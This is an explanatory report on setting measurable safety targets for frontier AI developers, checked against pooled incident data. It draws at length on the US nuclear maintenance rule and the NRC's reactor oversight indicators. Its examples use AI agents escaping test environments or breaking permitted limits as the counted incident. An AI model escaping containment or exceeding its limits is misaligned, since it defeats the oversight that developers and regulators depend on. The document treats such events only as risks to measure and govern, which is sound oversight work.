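# Setting AI developers' safety targets from shared incident and operating experience

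## What it means to set a safety target from shared experience

A safety target is a stated level of safety performance that a firm must meet or work towards. Nuclear plants, airlines and railways all have some form of safety target, and their regulators expect it to reflect what has gone wrong across the industry as well as at the firm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own safety thresholds. Incidents now occur at several of these companies, and none of them has a full record of those incidents. Should the law make them set measurable targets and check those targets against each other's experience? How could a regulator enforce that?

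### Terms

A developer might run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step, in an isolated test environment and count the runs in which an agent escapes. The number of escapes per 1,000 runs is a safety indicator, a measure the developer uses to check whether it is meeting a target. The target might be 0.2 escapes per 1,000 runs over a year. An alarm level is a value of the same indicator that prompts a review, an inspection or a corrective action when the indicator crosses it. If the target covers a year and the alarm level covers a month, a crossing in March can prompt action while the developer can still improve the annual figure. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, calls an alarm level a "trigger" and describes triggers as early warnings, though its safety management standard does not require one for every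 indicator.

Each frontier developer already publishes a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as skill at hacking, that calls for stronger safeguards. A safety target is instead about how often something goes wrong. A developer can respect all its capability thresholds and still have no figure for how often its agents escape.

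An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety or security boundary. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An agent that leaves its test environment has therefore caused an incident, even if it damages nothing outside. If a firewall blocks the attempt, that is a near miss. Wei and Heim (2025), however, use "incident" for both harmful events and near misses in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They found that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near harm. Counts from two firms that use different definitions cannot be meaningfully added together.

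Near misses are important for setting targets because serious harms are rare, and a handful of cases gives a poor estimate of their rate. But Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

Operating experience is the broader record of how equipment or systems have performed in use. It includes failures and near misses, and also the hours or runs without failure, which people tend to leave out. Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could have happened, such as hours, miles or agent runs. A pool combines incident and exposure data from several firms for all of them, or a regulator, to use. US nuclear power has one. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* gives averages across US commercial reactors for events as specific as a pump failing to start when needed. A plant can compare its own pumps' record with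 that average. Calibration means using such a comparison to set or correct a target.

### Three duties

A law can impose a duty to report incidents, a duty to set a safety target, or a duty to check that target against pooled incident and operating experience, and it can impose any one of these without the others. Proposals about AI incidents often treat the three duties as one.

A standing order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. This is an example of reporting without a safety target, since a company could comply in full even if its crash rate doubled. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the order does not adjust crash counts for exposure, so the reports alone cannot show which company's vehicles crash more often per mile.

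A law could also impose a duty to set a target without a duty to report. It might require each developer to publish a maximum escape rate and stay under it. A developer could then comply by meeting a limit ten times higher than its rivals', and without a reporting duty, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had met even that limit.

Under the US nuclear maintenance rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plant operators to set goals for their equipment that, "where practical, take into account industry-wide operating experience". Operators can check their goals against that experience only if someone has pooled it, but the same law need not create the pool. Firms can build one voluntarily, or a regulator can assemble one from reports it already receives.

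*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is one of several works that question whether requiring reports is enough to bring about improvement. It describes a gap between incident reports and concrete steps to reduce risk. A reporting duty ends when the report reaches the authority, whereas a target at least commits the firm to a level of performance, and missing it can oblige the firm to act.

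The duties can also conflict. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and concluded that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, since people who fear a fine stop volunteering information. They suggest that the two aims may need separate systems. The problem is worse for a pool that a regulator uses to judge targets. A firm has reason to leave out its worst events if reporting them will lead to an inspection, and the pool's quality depends on what firms report.

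The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, takes a similar worry further. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, it argues for mandatory reports of precisely defined incidents and says that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and other early signals better. Its members would file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the reporting duty narrow. The argument still has some force, because serious reports could be missed among many trivial ones. But reporting would remain voluntary for near misses and other early signals, which are the events common enough to calibrate a target with.

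### Performance-based and prescriptive rules

A prescriptive rule lays down steps, while a performance-based rule requires a result and leaves the method to the firm. *Lessons Learned from Early Implementation of The Maintenance Rule* (1995), by NRC staff members Petrone, Correia and Black, argues that prescriptive rules are easier to enforce because the plant has a clearer idea of what to do and the inspector of what to look at. Its examples are the NRC's rules on fire protection and on leak tests of reactor containments, which specify such things as test frequencies, test pressures, training and record keeping. But prescriptive rules can prevent a plant from using a cheaper or more effective method that it knows about. A performance-based rule lets the plant use that method and concentrate on the equipment that matters most for safety, but compliance is harder to define and therefore harder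 to enforce.

Petrone and colleagues report that plant operators clearly preferred performance-based rules, but that their trade body then asked the NRC to write its inspection procedure early because the rule lacked the details the industry needed for its own guidance. Those details went into the guidance and the inspection manual instead. Petrone and colleagues also note that the maintenance rule, though known as performance-based, prescribes some steps, including a periodic evaluation.

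A prescriptive rule for agents might specify how a developer must isolate a test environment. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon, but a new kind of agent might make the rule obsolete within months. A performance-based rule would set a maximum escape rate and let the developer's engineers decide how to isolate the environment, which works only if somebody can measure escapes reliably.

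The three duties fall at different points on this scale. Reporting is mostly prescriptive because it specifies a form and a deadline, while meeting a target is about results. Checking a target against a pool falls in between, because an inspector can easily establish whether a developer looked at the pool but would find it much harder to establish whether the developer drew a reasonable conclusion from it.

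### Rates, and what a clean record proves

An incident rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. Public discussion of AI incidents mostly gives the number of events without the exposure. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, which reports 149 documented incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper interprets the rise as a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to assure safety. That may be right, but the counts cannot establish it, because if use of AI grew faster than incidents did, the risk per use fell. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists among the basic problems with raw counts that they do not distinguish AI systems that do more harm from those that more people use.

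Researchers have tried to estimate the missing denominator from public data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incident counts by a measure that approximates exposure for each kind of system, and corrects for reports that arrive days or months after the event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of use based on user numbers, computing volume and spending. It describes its incident index as very noisy, because the index mixes actual harms with thwarted misuse and untested legal claims, and reports that three annual data points cannot establish a trend. These efforts are useful but far from a standard that a regulator could hold a company to. Better figures would have to come from the developers, who know how many runs they made.

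When a firm reports no incidents, even good exposure data can only put an upper limit on its risk. Suppose that each run has the same probability p of an escape and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without an escape is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who read of operations with a complication rate of zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of 100 patients with no adverse events, where the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

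So a developer with no escapes in 10,000 runs has shown, at that level of confidence, that its rate is below about 0.3 per 1,000. It would need 15,000 clean runs to show that it meets a target of 0.2 per 1,000. Five developers with 10,000 clean runs each could together show a rate below 0.06 per 1,000, provided that their systems share one underlying rate. This tighter bound is the statistical case for pooling data, but the assumption of a shared rate is problematic.

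### An invented example

In this invented example, five developers each make 10,000 agent runs in a year and report 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 boundary violations, meaning runs in which an agent did something outside its permitted limits. That makes 20 violations in 50,000 runs, a pooled rate of 0.4 per 1,000.

If every developer had that rate, each would average four violations, though the actual counts would vary. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, the probability that a particular developer would record 12 or more is about 0.001. The probability that at least one of the five developers would do so is about 0.005. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a count of 12, and a regulator would want to visit the developer that recorded it.

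Suppose the regulator sets everyone's target at the pooled mean of 0.4 violations per 1,000 runs. Without the worst developer, the rate is 8 violations in 40,000 runs, or 0.2 per 1,000, so including that developer doubles the number of violations the target allows the other four. The developer with 3 violations could have one more and still comply. Setting the target at the median developer's rate would bring it back to 0.2, because the middle count is 2 whether the worst developer has 12 violations or 50.

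The developer with 3 violations now misses a target of 0.2. But a developer whose true rate was exactly 0.2 would record 3 or more in about one year out of three, so a developer punished for that result would mostly be punished for bad luck. An alarm level can therefore be higher than the target. If the alarm level were six violations in 10,000 runs, a developer with a true rate of 0.2 would set it off less than 2% of the time, and the developer with 12 would still be far over it.

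These calculations depend on how people count incidents and runs. The 12 violations might all come from one faulty permission setting. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many. If the 12 violations count as one, the outlier disappears. A shared cause would also mean that the runs were not independent, in which case neither the 0.001 nor the 3/n bound holds. Runs may also differ in length, and an agent that works for a day has more opportunity to break a rule than one that works for five minutes.

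The developer with 12 violations might instead have the best monitoring. Lin and colleagues warn that differences in logging and reporting can look like differences in performance, and that the company operating a system usually has the most complete exposure data but also a stake in the result. A regulator that visits the developer with 12 violations would benefit from also visiting the developer with one, to ask how it looks for violations.

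## The US nuclear maintenance rule and its duty to consider industry experience

The US nuclear maintenance rule is the closest legal precedent for a duty to check safety targets against an industry's experience. The rule (10 CFR 50.65) requires the owner of each power reactor to set goals for its equipment. These goals must be "commensurate with safety" and must, where practical, take industry-wide operating experience into account. Soon after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its inspections in 1996, it cited many owners over the "commensurate with safety" requirement. Inspectors had much less basis for enforcing the requirement to consider industry experience, partly because of its wording and partly because the industry's shared records contained few failure rates.

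### Why the NRC wrote the rule

In the 1980s the NRC became concerned that faults outside the nuclear part of a plant, such as in a turbine or cooling-water pump, were causing scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns. Existing regulations did not cover most of this equipment, according to *Maintenance Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's executive director for its commissioners. NRC teams inspected maintenance at all the plants in the late 1980s. Petrone and colleagues report that the teams found the programs adequate and improving, but with some common weaknesses. Owners did not always find the root cause of a failure, so it happened again. They also tracked too few trends in equipment performance and gave too little thought to risk when scheduling maintenance.

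The foreword to NUMARC's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) traces plant owners' efforts to improve maintenance back to 1982 and describes good maintenance as good business. (NUMARC was the industry's trade body and later became the Nuclear Energy Institute.) The NRC's commissioners acknowledged the progress but noted that poor maintenance was still causing equipment failures and plant events. They also wanted a firmer basis for enforcement, because existing regulations did not make clear what the NRC expected of a maintenance program.

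The NRC published the rule on July 10, 1991, and gave owners five years to prepare. The rule made them measure whether the maintenance they already did was effective. It did not require new maintenance methods or change how often owners did preventive work, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*.

### How the rule works

An owner first decides which structures, systems and components ("systems" for short) fall under the rule. All safety-related systems do. Other systems do if operators rely on them in an accident or in emergency procedures, or if their failure could disable a safety-related system or cause a scram.

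The word "could" led to disputes. One owner left out the system that electrically grounds the site because it had caused no significant trouble. Another left out the circulating water system, which cools the plant's condenser, arguing that it was very reliable and had never caused a scram there. NRC staff rejected both arguments. To decide whether the rule covered a system, they assumed that it failed and considered only what would follow. Owners therefore could not exclude a system from monitoring because of its clean record.

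The owner then ranks the systems by risk, usually with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), a later revision of NUMARC's guideline, gives three tests:

- The analyst assumes that the system has failed. If the estimated frequency of core damage at least doubles, the system probably counts as risk-significant.
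- The analyst assumes that the system never fails. It probably counts if this would reduce the frequency of core damage by more than about 0.5%.
- The analyst lists the combinations of failures that together account for about 90% of the core damage frequency. The systems in those combinations probably count.

The tests select different systems. For example, making a very reliable backup pump perfect would barely lower the risk, but losing it could more than double the risk. A panel of people who know the plant and its risk model therefore reviews all the results and makes the final choice. At the nine plants the NRC visited in 1994 and 1995, owners classed 19% to 48% of the systems under the rule as risk-significant.

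Each risk-significant system and each standby system gets a performance criterion, which is a required level of reliability, availability or physical condition. Standby systems are included because a fault in idle equipment may stay hidden until somebody tests or needs it. If the risk model assumes a system is available 95% of the time, the criterion might be 95% availability. For the remaining systems, the owner uses indicators for the whole plant, such as unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation.

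While a system meets its criterion, the owner keeps it in category (a)(2), named after a paragraph of the rule, and relies on ordinary preventive maintenance. If the system misses the criterion, the owner has to find out why, and especially whether appropriate maintenance should have prevented the failure. If a preventable failure caused the miss, the owner should move the system to category (a)(1), set a goal for it and monitor its progress. The owner should also set a goal if a second preventable failure has the same cause as the first, despite an attempt to correct it, even if the system still meets its criterion.

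A performance criterion works like an alarm level, and the goal is the safety target. An owner breaks the rule by failing to monitor the system or to take appropriate corrective action, not just by missing a criterion or goal. The system can return to category (a)(2) after two or three successive periods of acceptable performance, depending on how often the owner tests it, or once a documented assessment confirms that the owner has found and corrected the cause.

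The owner must also re-evaluate its goals, monitoring and preventive maintenance once per refueling cycle, and at least every 24 months. The NRC originally required this every year. The evaluation must balance reliability against availability, because maintenance prevents failures but often takes equipment out of service. It must also consider industry-wide operating experience, again "where practical".

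### The industry's guideline

The rule is short, and much of this procedure comes from the guideline, NUMARC 93-01. NUMARC wrote it and tested it on several systems while NRC staff observed, and the NRC endorsed it in June 1993. An owner may use another method, which the NRC judges case by case. But all nine pilot plants and all of the first 18 plants the NRC inspected after 1996 used the guideline. The industry has revised it several times, and the NRC lists the fourth revision of its own endorsing guide as current.

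The maintenance rule makes monitoring against goals the norm (category (a)(1)), but an owner can avoid it by demonstrating that preventive maintenance is working (category (a)(2)). NUMARC's guideline starts nearly every system in category (a)(2), and an owner sets a goal only when performance is poor. This limits the duty to consider industry experience, because the rule requires owners to consider it when setting goals, and under the guideline most systems have none. Petrone and colleagues accepted NUMARC's approach, though they thought an owner could equally well put most systems in category (a)(1). The guideline partly makes up for the limit by advising owners to consider industry experience, where practical, in their performance criteria for risk-significant systems. The periodic evaluation also covers systems in both categories.

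The guideline uses industry experience most concretely in its definition of a preventable failure. Its examples include failures of a kind that other plants have already had and that timely maintenance could have prevented. Suppose a valve sticks at one plant, the industry circulates a report of the cause, and the same kind of valve later sticks for the same reason at a second plant. The second plant's owner would have difficulty calling the failure unforeseeable, because an inspector could point to the earlier report. However, the definition applies only after a failure and does not give the owner a target failure rate.

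The Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance also covers new plants, which have no operating record. Their owners can either put systems in category (a)(1) and monitor them against goals until a record builds up, or rely on the experience of a comparable plant. If they rely on another plant, they have to determine, among other things, that the designs are similar enough, that the other plant maintains its equipment effectively and that the two plants share their operating experience. The developer of a new AI model has a similar problem, and would have to show that the record of an earlier model, or of a rival's model, is relevant.

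### The pilot visits of 1994–95

Between September 1994 and March 1995, NRC teams visited nine plants whose owners had volunteered to apply the rule early. Petrone and colleagues concluded that the performance-based approach was practical and that the NRC could inspect it. They were less satisfied with how owners used industry experience.

Practice varied widely. At one plant, engineers had considered information from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety organization, for some goals but not for others. The plant's written procedure required them to review only one industry database. At another, engineers had considered industry experience for the goals that the team reviewed, but no procedure explicitly told them to. Several owners agreed to change their procedures. Access to the records also varied. At some plants each engineer could search them from a computer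 terminal, while at others engineers had to fill in a form and wait for someone else to search.

A more basic problem was that the databases mostly described particular equipment failures and generally lacked reliability and availability figures. An engineer might learn that a valve had stuck at another plant, and why, but not how often such valves stick per 1,000 operations. The owners also had not established a systematic way to collect such figures from each other. The NRC team recognized this only in internal meetings after the visits, so it had not raised the matter with the plants. It acknowledged that the goals may have reflected some industry data indirectly, through the generic failure rates in owners' risk models.

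Descriptions of failures were still useful for repairs, where an engineer needs to know how similar equipment has failed. At one plant a faulty transmitter was causing trouble in the system that measures reactor pressure. The engineer responsible found the cause by studying industry experience and tracking the performance of similar transmitters, and the repair worked. At another plant, a pump that supplies emergency cooling water ran too fast and shut itself down four times in about five months. The owner blamed a faulty circuit card for three of the shutdowns and replaced it at least the first two times. The team thought that a more thorough investigation of the first failure might have prevented the rest.

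Some owners were reluctant to put systems in category (a)(1) because they feared that the NRC or their own managers would take it as a sign of poor maintenance. Owners at the nine plants had placed only 29 of 874 systems there, or about 3%. There are other possible explanations for this low number. The guideline starts nearly every system in category (a)(2), the owners were still at an early stage, and at eight of the nine plants the team found no system in its sample that was in the wrong category.

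The team nevertheless responded to the concern by assuring owners that the NRC would not count (a)(1) systems against them in its performance grades, and by warning managers not to use the number of these systems as a measure of performance either. The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2015 guideline still contains a similar warning. AI developers would have the same reason to hesitate if admitting that a safeguard had missed its target made them look worse than competitors who admitted nothing.

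Many owners had also set goals or criteria of zero preventable failures, or 100% reliability. Such a goal gives the owner no trend to follow. Suppose a pump fails to start once in 100 attempts on average, this is good enough for safety, and the owner tests it every month. Over three years, the chance of at least one failure in 36 tests is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%, so the pump could easily miss a zero-failure goal even though it is reliable enough. A pump that was slowly deteriorating could meet the same goal until its first failure. Petrone and colleagues recommended adding measures that give earlier warning. They had a similar objection to an owner that considered a building acceptable as long as it did not disable the equipment inside. Under that criterion, a leaking roof would pass until the water made something fail. They suggested "no water leaks" instead.

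Averages could also hide problems. One plant had two pumps, either of which could transfer enough fuel to its emergency generators, and the owner did not monitor them separately. One pump could have deteriorated badly while the other kept the system's test results normal. The team asked owners to monitor each duplicate line of equipment separately. Similarly, when data is pooled across firms, a good industry average can hide a serious problem at one firm.

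### What the first inspections found

The rule took effect on July 10, 1996, and the NRC planned to inspect every owner's program within two years. By mid-February 1997 it had completed 18 of these baseline inspections. Callan reported that owners had generally implemented the rule adequately, but a few had weak programs because they hadn't started seriously until the final year.

Inspectors found two problems at most of the plants. Many owners could not show that their goals and criteria were commensurate with safety, and they had allowed every system the same number of preventable failures per refueling cycle, regardless of how often it had to operate. If the allowance is two failures, a pump that starts 200 times in a cycle can fail 1% of the time, but a pump that starts only 20 times can fail 10% of the time. If the plant's risk model uses a 1% failure rate for both, the limit for the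 rarely used pump is ten times too loose.

Many owners also did not set both reliability and unavailability criteria for their most safety-significant systems. Without both, an owner cannot tell whether it is reducing failures only by keeping equipment out of service for too long.

NRC staff had finished considering enforcement for 11 of the 18 inspections. Two of those 11 found no violations, and the other nine led to proposed enforcement action. One plant had a Severity Level III violation, serious enough for what the NRC calls escalated enforcement, but the NRC imposed no fine. The other eight plants had one or more violations at the less serious Level IV. Callan attributes many citations to reliability criteria that lacked a sound technical basis. Some others arose because owners were reluctant to classify failures as preventable and so did not monitor the systems properly. Callan mentions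 no citation for ignoring industry experience.

The Nuclear Energy Institute and some owners objected that the NRC was applying a new interpretation and should hold off enforcement until it issued more guidance. NRC staff replied that owners had always needed a sound basis for their numbers, but the staff still added a clarification to the NRC's guide. Inspectors had more difficulty with buildings and other structures, because the industry had not finished its guidance on monitoring them. At 15 of the 18 plants, inspectors either did not assess this part of the program or could not decide whether it complied.

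The NRC used industry experience as evidence in disputes about the rule's scope. Several owners had left emergency lighting or communications systems out of that scope. NRC staff maintained that industry experience had shown these systems to be necessary in accidents and emergency procedures, and concluded that they generally belonged under the rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute cited the same systems as examples of the NRC applying the rule too broadly.

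### From "should" to "shall"

The original rule said that owners "should" assess how taking equipment out of service for maintenance would affect the safety of the whole plant before doing so. Because this was not a requirement, inspectors could not enforce it when they found some weak assessments. In March 1997, Callan thought the NRC did not need to change the provision, because owners were in effect treating it as binding.

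That judgment did not last long. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3)*, reported on 50 baseline inspections. All 50 plants had programs for these assessments, but at 5 of them the owners had failed to carry out assessments their own programs called for. Inspectors found weaknesses in the programs at another 19. Some of the 5 plants appeared to have run at substantially greater risk than their owners realized. Owners were also doing more maintenance with the reactor running, partly to shorten refueling shutdowns as competition in the electricity market grew. The Nuclear Energy Institute itself asked the NRC to replace "should" with "shall". The NRC amended the rule in July 1999 to make the assessments compulsory.

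In May 2025 President Trump ordered a much broader revision through Executive Order 14300. The NRC describes it as a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and must issue final rules by November 2026. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures. Power Magazine reports that the package affects eight parts of the regulations, including Part 50, which contains the maintenance rule. The report mentions emergency preparedness, quality assurance and siting, among other subjects, but not maintenance monitoring. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists two other rules under the order, including one called the Sunset Rule, as complete by September. It is unclear whether any of these rules changes section 50.65. The NRC describes the July proposal as a move towards flexible, performance-based rules, and the maintenance rule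 already works that way.

### What an inspector can enforce

The duty to consider industry experience is legally stronger than the old sentence, which said "should." The periodic evaluation, for example, "shall be conducted taking into account" that experience where practical. A plant owner with no process for considering it would violate the rule. An inspector can check whether the plant has a procedure, whether its engineers followed it, and whether they missed a relevant event in the records.

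The resulting target is harder to challenge. Suppose that similar pumps elsewhere fail once in 1,000 starts. An owner notes the figure, records that its own pumps work in harsher conditions, and sets a goal of one failure in 100 starts. The inspector may find the explanation weak, but the owner has taken industry experience into account. The rule's wording does not specify how close to the industry's rate the goal must be, or who has to prove that a difference is justified. The owner can also argue that using the data was not practical, which would often have been a reasonable defense in 1995, given the databases that the pilot teams saw.

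"Commensurate with safety" is hardly more precise, but inspectors were able to enforce it, apparently because they had a number to compare the target with. The plants' risk models assumed a reliability for important systems, so an owner who allowed many more failures than its own model assumed was contradicting itself. The comparison was even clearer for emergency diesel generators, because many owners had already committed to a reliability of 0.95 or 0.975 under a separate rule on power blackouts. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1995), a revision of the guide that endorsed the industry's guideline, allowed them to use the same figures under the maintenance rule.

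Inspectors had no comparable figure for industry experience. The Idaho National Laboratory now publishes averages that could provide one for many kinds of equipment, though an owner could still explain why its plant differs. Frontier AI developers have no such averages.

Even with numbers to compare, enforcement took a lot of staff time. Because each owner had designed its own program, inspectors had to understand each one before they could judge it. A team usually had a leader, four inspectors (one of them an expert in risk models) and a headquarters specialist to keep decisions consistent. Each inspection took a week of preparation, a week at the plant and a week of writing. More than 800 NRC staff received training on the rule. Callan concluded that performance-based rules probably take more of a regulator's resources than prescriptive ones, at least while they are being introduced.

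Callan also advised the NRC to put only binding requirements in such rules and, where practical, to define minimum standards of performance. The maintenance rule set no minimum because the NRC had not found one practical for so many kinds of equipment.

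## US reactor oversight and alarm levels set from fleet data

Under the maintenance rule, plant owners set their own goals, and NRC inspectors had to argue over each one. In April 2000 the NRC started the Reactor Oversight Process, under which it sets alarm levels itself. It based many of these levels on records from the whole US reactor fleet. A plant that crosses one can expect more inspection.

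### From grades to color bands

Before 2000 the NRC periodically graded each plant, and critics found the grades inconsistent and subjective. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* traces the end of that system to March 1996, when *Time* magazine put safety problems at the Millstone plant on its cover. In 1998 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) proposed eleven indicators with fixed thresholds. NRC staff expanded the set to twenty in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (1999), which laid the foundation for the new process.

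Owners report their indicators every quarter. The NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* made this voluntary, which let the process start sooner. The indicators include unplanned scrams, the time that emergency generators are out of service, and performance in emergency drills. Each value falls into a color band. For scrams, the 1999 paper proposed these:

| Band | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation | Meaning | NRC response |
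|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | Normal for the fleet | Baseline inspection only |
| White | More than 3 | Outside the normal range, with little loss of safety margin | Possible extra oversight |
| Yellow | More than 6 | Still acceptable, with a significant loss of margin | Specific NRC action |
| Red | More than 25 | Unacceptable | Plant not normally allowed to operate |

The NRC also assigns colors to inspection findings and considers them together with the indicators. A single white result usually leads the NRC to inspect for the cause. Several poor results can lead to a team inspection, and the worst can lead to an order suspending operation. The response follows a published table, though NRC managers can depart from it if they give a reason.

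### The first boundary

To set the threshold between green and white, NRC staff needed to know what was normal. NEI gave them charts of the highest value each plant had recorded on an indicator, and the staff chose a round number that would put about 95% of plants in the green band. The scram data covered the previous three years, during which the vast majority of plants consistently had fewer than three scrams a year. The data on equipment out of service ran from mid-1995 to mid-1998, but each value was a three-year average, so the earliest values included data from 1992.

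The staff had considered setting the boundary at the mean plus two standard deviations, but a few very bad plants could have loosened that limit for every plant, just as they would loosen a target set at the pooled mean. The 95% method avoids this because it depends only on how many plants exceed the boundary, not by how far.

Some indicators had much less data. For workers' radiation exposure, 28 sites supplied records from January 1996 to September 1998, which showed an average of about 1.3 lapses in control per site. The staff calculated that about 95% of sites would have no more than five lapses in three years, and a panel of NRC and industry experts set the alarm level at six. Plants had kept such inconsistent records on security equipment that the experts used their own judgment to choose an alarm level of 95% availability.

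### Why the higher boundaries needed risk models

Fleet data can show that a plant is unusual but not that it is dangerous, because 95% of plants would still be green even if every plant were unsafe. Few or no plants also had results bad enough to show where yellow or red should begin.

For the higher boundaries, the staff therefore used plants' risk models. They increased the number of scrams in each model until the estimated frequency of core damage rose by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which marked the boundary between white and yellow. A rise of 1 in 10,000 marked the boundary between yellow and red. The 1 in 100,000 figure came from an existing NRC guide, under which the agency would not accept a permanent plant change that added more risk than that.

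NRC staff and contractors used 13 models, and NEI supplied results from 12 more. About five scrams a year were enough to reach the first figure at the most sensitive plants, while it took 70 at one plant. The staff set the boundary at six. The red boundary was so high that the staff called it "realistically unachievable".

The models would have been a poor basis for setting the first boundary. At most of the plants, scrams could rise to five a year without adding 1 in 100,000 to the estimated risk, although a plant that went from one scram a year to five would clearly have a problem. The models also use long-run averages, so they leave out the chance variation in a plant's count from year to year, which the spread of results across the fleet includes.

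The staff could not find a usable link to core damage for some indicators. Two of them, large unplanned power changes and safety system failures, have no yellow or red band for this reason. The staff also found that one boundary could not suit every design. The Palo Verde plant in Arizona lacks a backup method of removing heat that other plants have. About 1.2 complicated scrams a year would raise its risk by 1 in 100,000, compared with 3.5 or more at the other four plants compared. The proposed boundary of 10 in three years was nearly three times too loose for Palo Verde, so the staff recommended treating such plants separately.

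### The Mitigating Systems Performance Index

The NRC later replaced its indicators of equipment out of service with the Mitigating Systems Performance Index. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) explains that the same indicator value can mean very different risks at different plants. The index therefore uses each plant's own risk model. For each important safety system, such as the emergency generators, the calculation has four steps:

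1. The owner records how long the equipment was out of service, how often it failed, and how much it ran or how often it had to start.
2. The owner combines the plant's failures with an industry-wide starting estimate to get a failure rate.
3. The owner compares the failure rate and the time out of service with baseline values, and uses the plant's risk model to convert the differences into changes in core damage frequency.
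4. The owner adds the changes together. The total is an estimated change in risk, which the NRC can compare directly with a risk boundary.

NEI's *Methodologies for Computing the Unavailability Index, the Unreliability Index and Component Performance* (2005) adds a separate limit on component failures, which can identify equipment that fails far too often even if the risk model gives it little weight.

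The second step uses Bayesian updating, which means starting with an estimate and revising it as evidence arrives. This is needed because safety equipment rarely fails, so one plant may have only a failure or two to count. In a draft of the method, NEI (2002) gives the rate of failures while running as (*N* + *a*)/(*T* + *b*). *N* is the number of failures in the previous 12 quarters, *T* is the number of hours the equipment ran, and *a* and *b* come from industry experience. In effect, each plant starts with a record of *a* failures in *b* hours and adds its own.

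The same method works for equipment that has to start on demand. Suppose that pumps across the industry fail once in 100 demands, a rate of 0.01. The regulator could write this as 0.5 failures in 50 demands. A plant then tests its pump 50 times:

- With one failure, the estimate becomes (0.5 + 1)/(50 + 50), or 0.015.
- With no failures, it becomes 0.5/100, or 0.005.

The plant's data alone would give a failure rate of 0.02 in the first case and zero in the second. Zero is too low, since every pump can fail, and 0.02 rests on a single event. The starting estimate matters most when a plant has little data. After one failure in five demands, the plant's data alone would give a rate of 0.2, but the combined estimate is about 0.027. Once the plant has thousands of demands of its own, the industry's 50 hardly affect the estimate.

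The regulator also has to decide how much weight to give the industry's record. If it treated the same rate of 0.01 as 5 failures in 500 demands, one failure in 50 tests would raise the estimate only to about 0.011. The 2002 draft cites a method published by Corwin Atwood in 1996, which keeps the industry average but otherwise assumes as little as possible. In practice, this method counts the industry's record as about half a failure.

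Even a starting estimate that carries little weight can mislead when a plant is unlike the rest of the industry. A pump with a true failure rate of 0.05, five times the industry average, has about an 8% chance of passing all 50 tests. Its estimated failure rate would then be 0.005, half the average. For a good pump, a single unlucky failure can raise the estimate from 0.005 to 0.015. The industry figure can also go out of date if equipment improves, which would most affect plants with little data of their own.

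A regulator could likewise base the starting estimate for a developer's new AI agent on violation rates for earlier agents. The developer would first have to show that the older record was relevant, as with new reactors under the maintenance rule.

### Mostly green

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts, reviewed the new boundaries as the process began. In the NRC's *Revised Reactor Oversight Process*, some members objected that the 95% line was too high to give early warning. They argued that most indicators would always be green and might add little useful information.

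The indicator stays green unless a plant has more than three scrams in a year. If a plant's average doubles from one scram a year to two, the chance of more than three in a given year is only about 14%, so the indicator would stay green in about six years out of seven.

Later results also fit the members' prediction. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the average number of non-green indicators per year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Every non-green indicator in the later period involved a disturbance to plant operation, such as a scram, so the indicators for other subjects apparently stayed green for ten years. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of 95 reactors were in the best performance category for 2025, a category that also reflects inspection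 findings.

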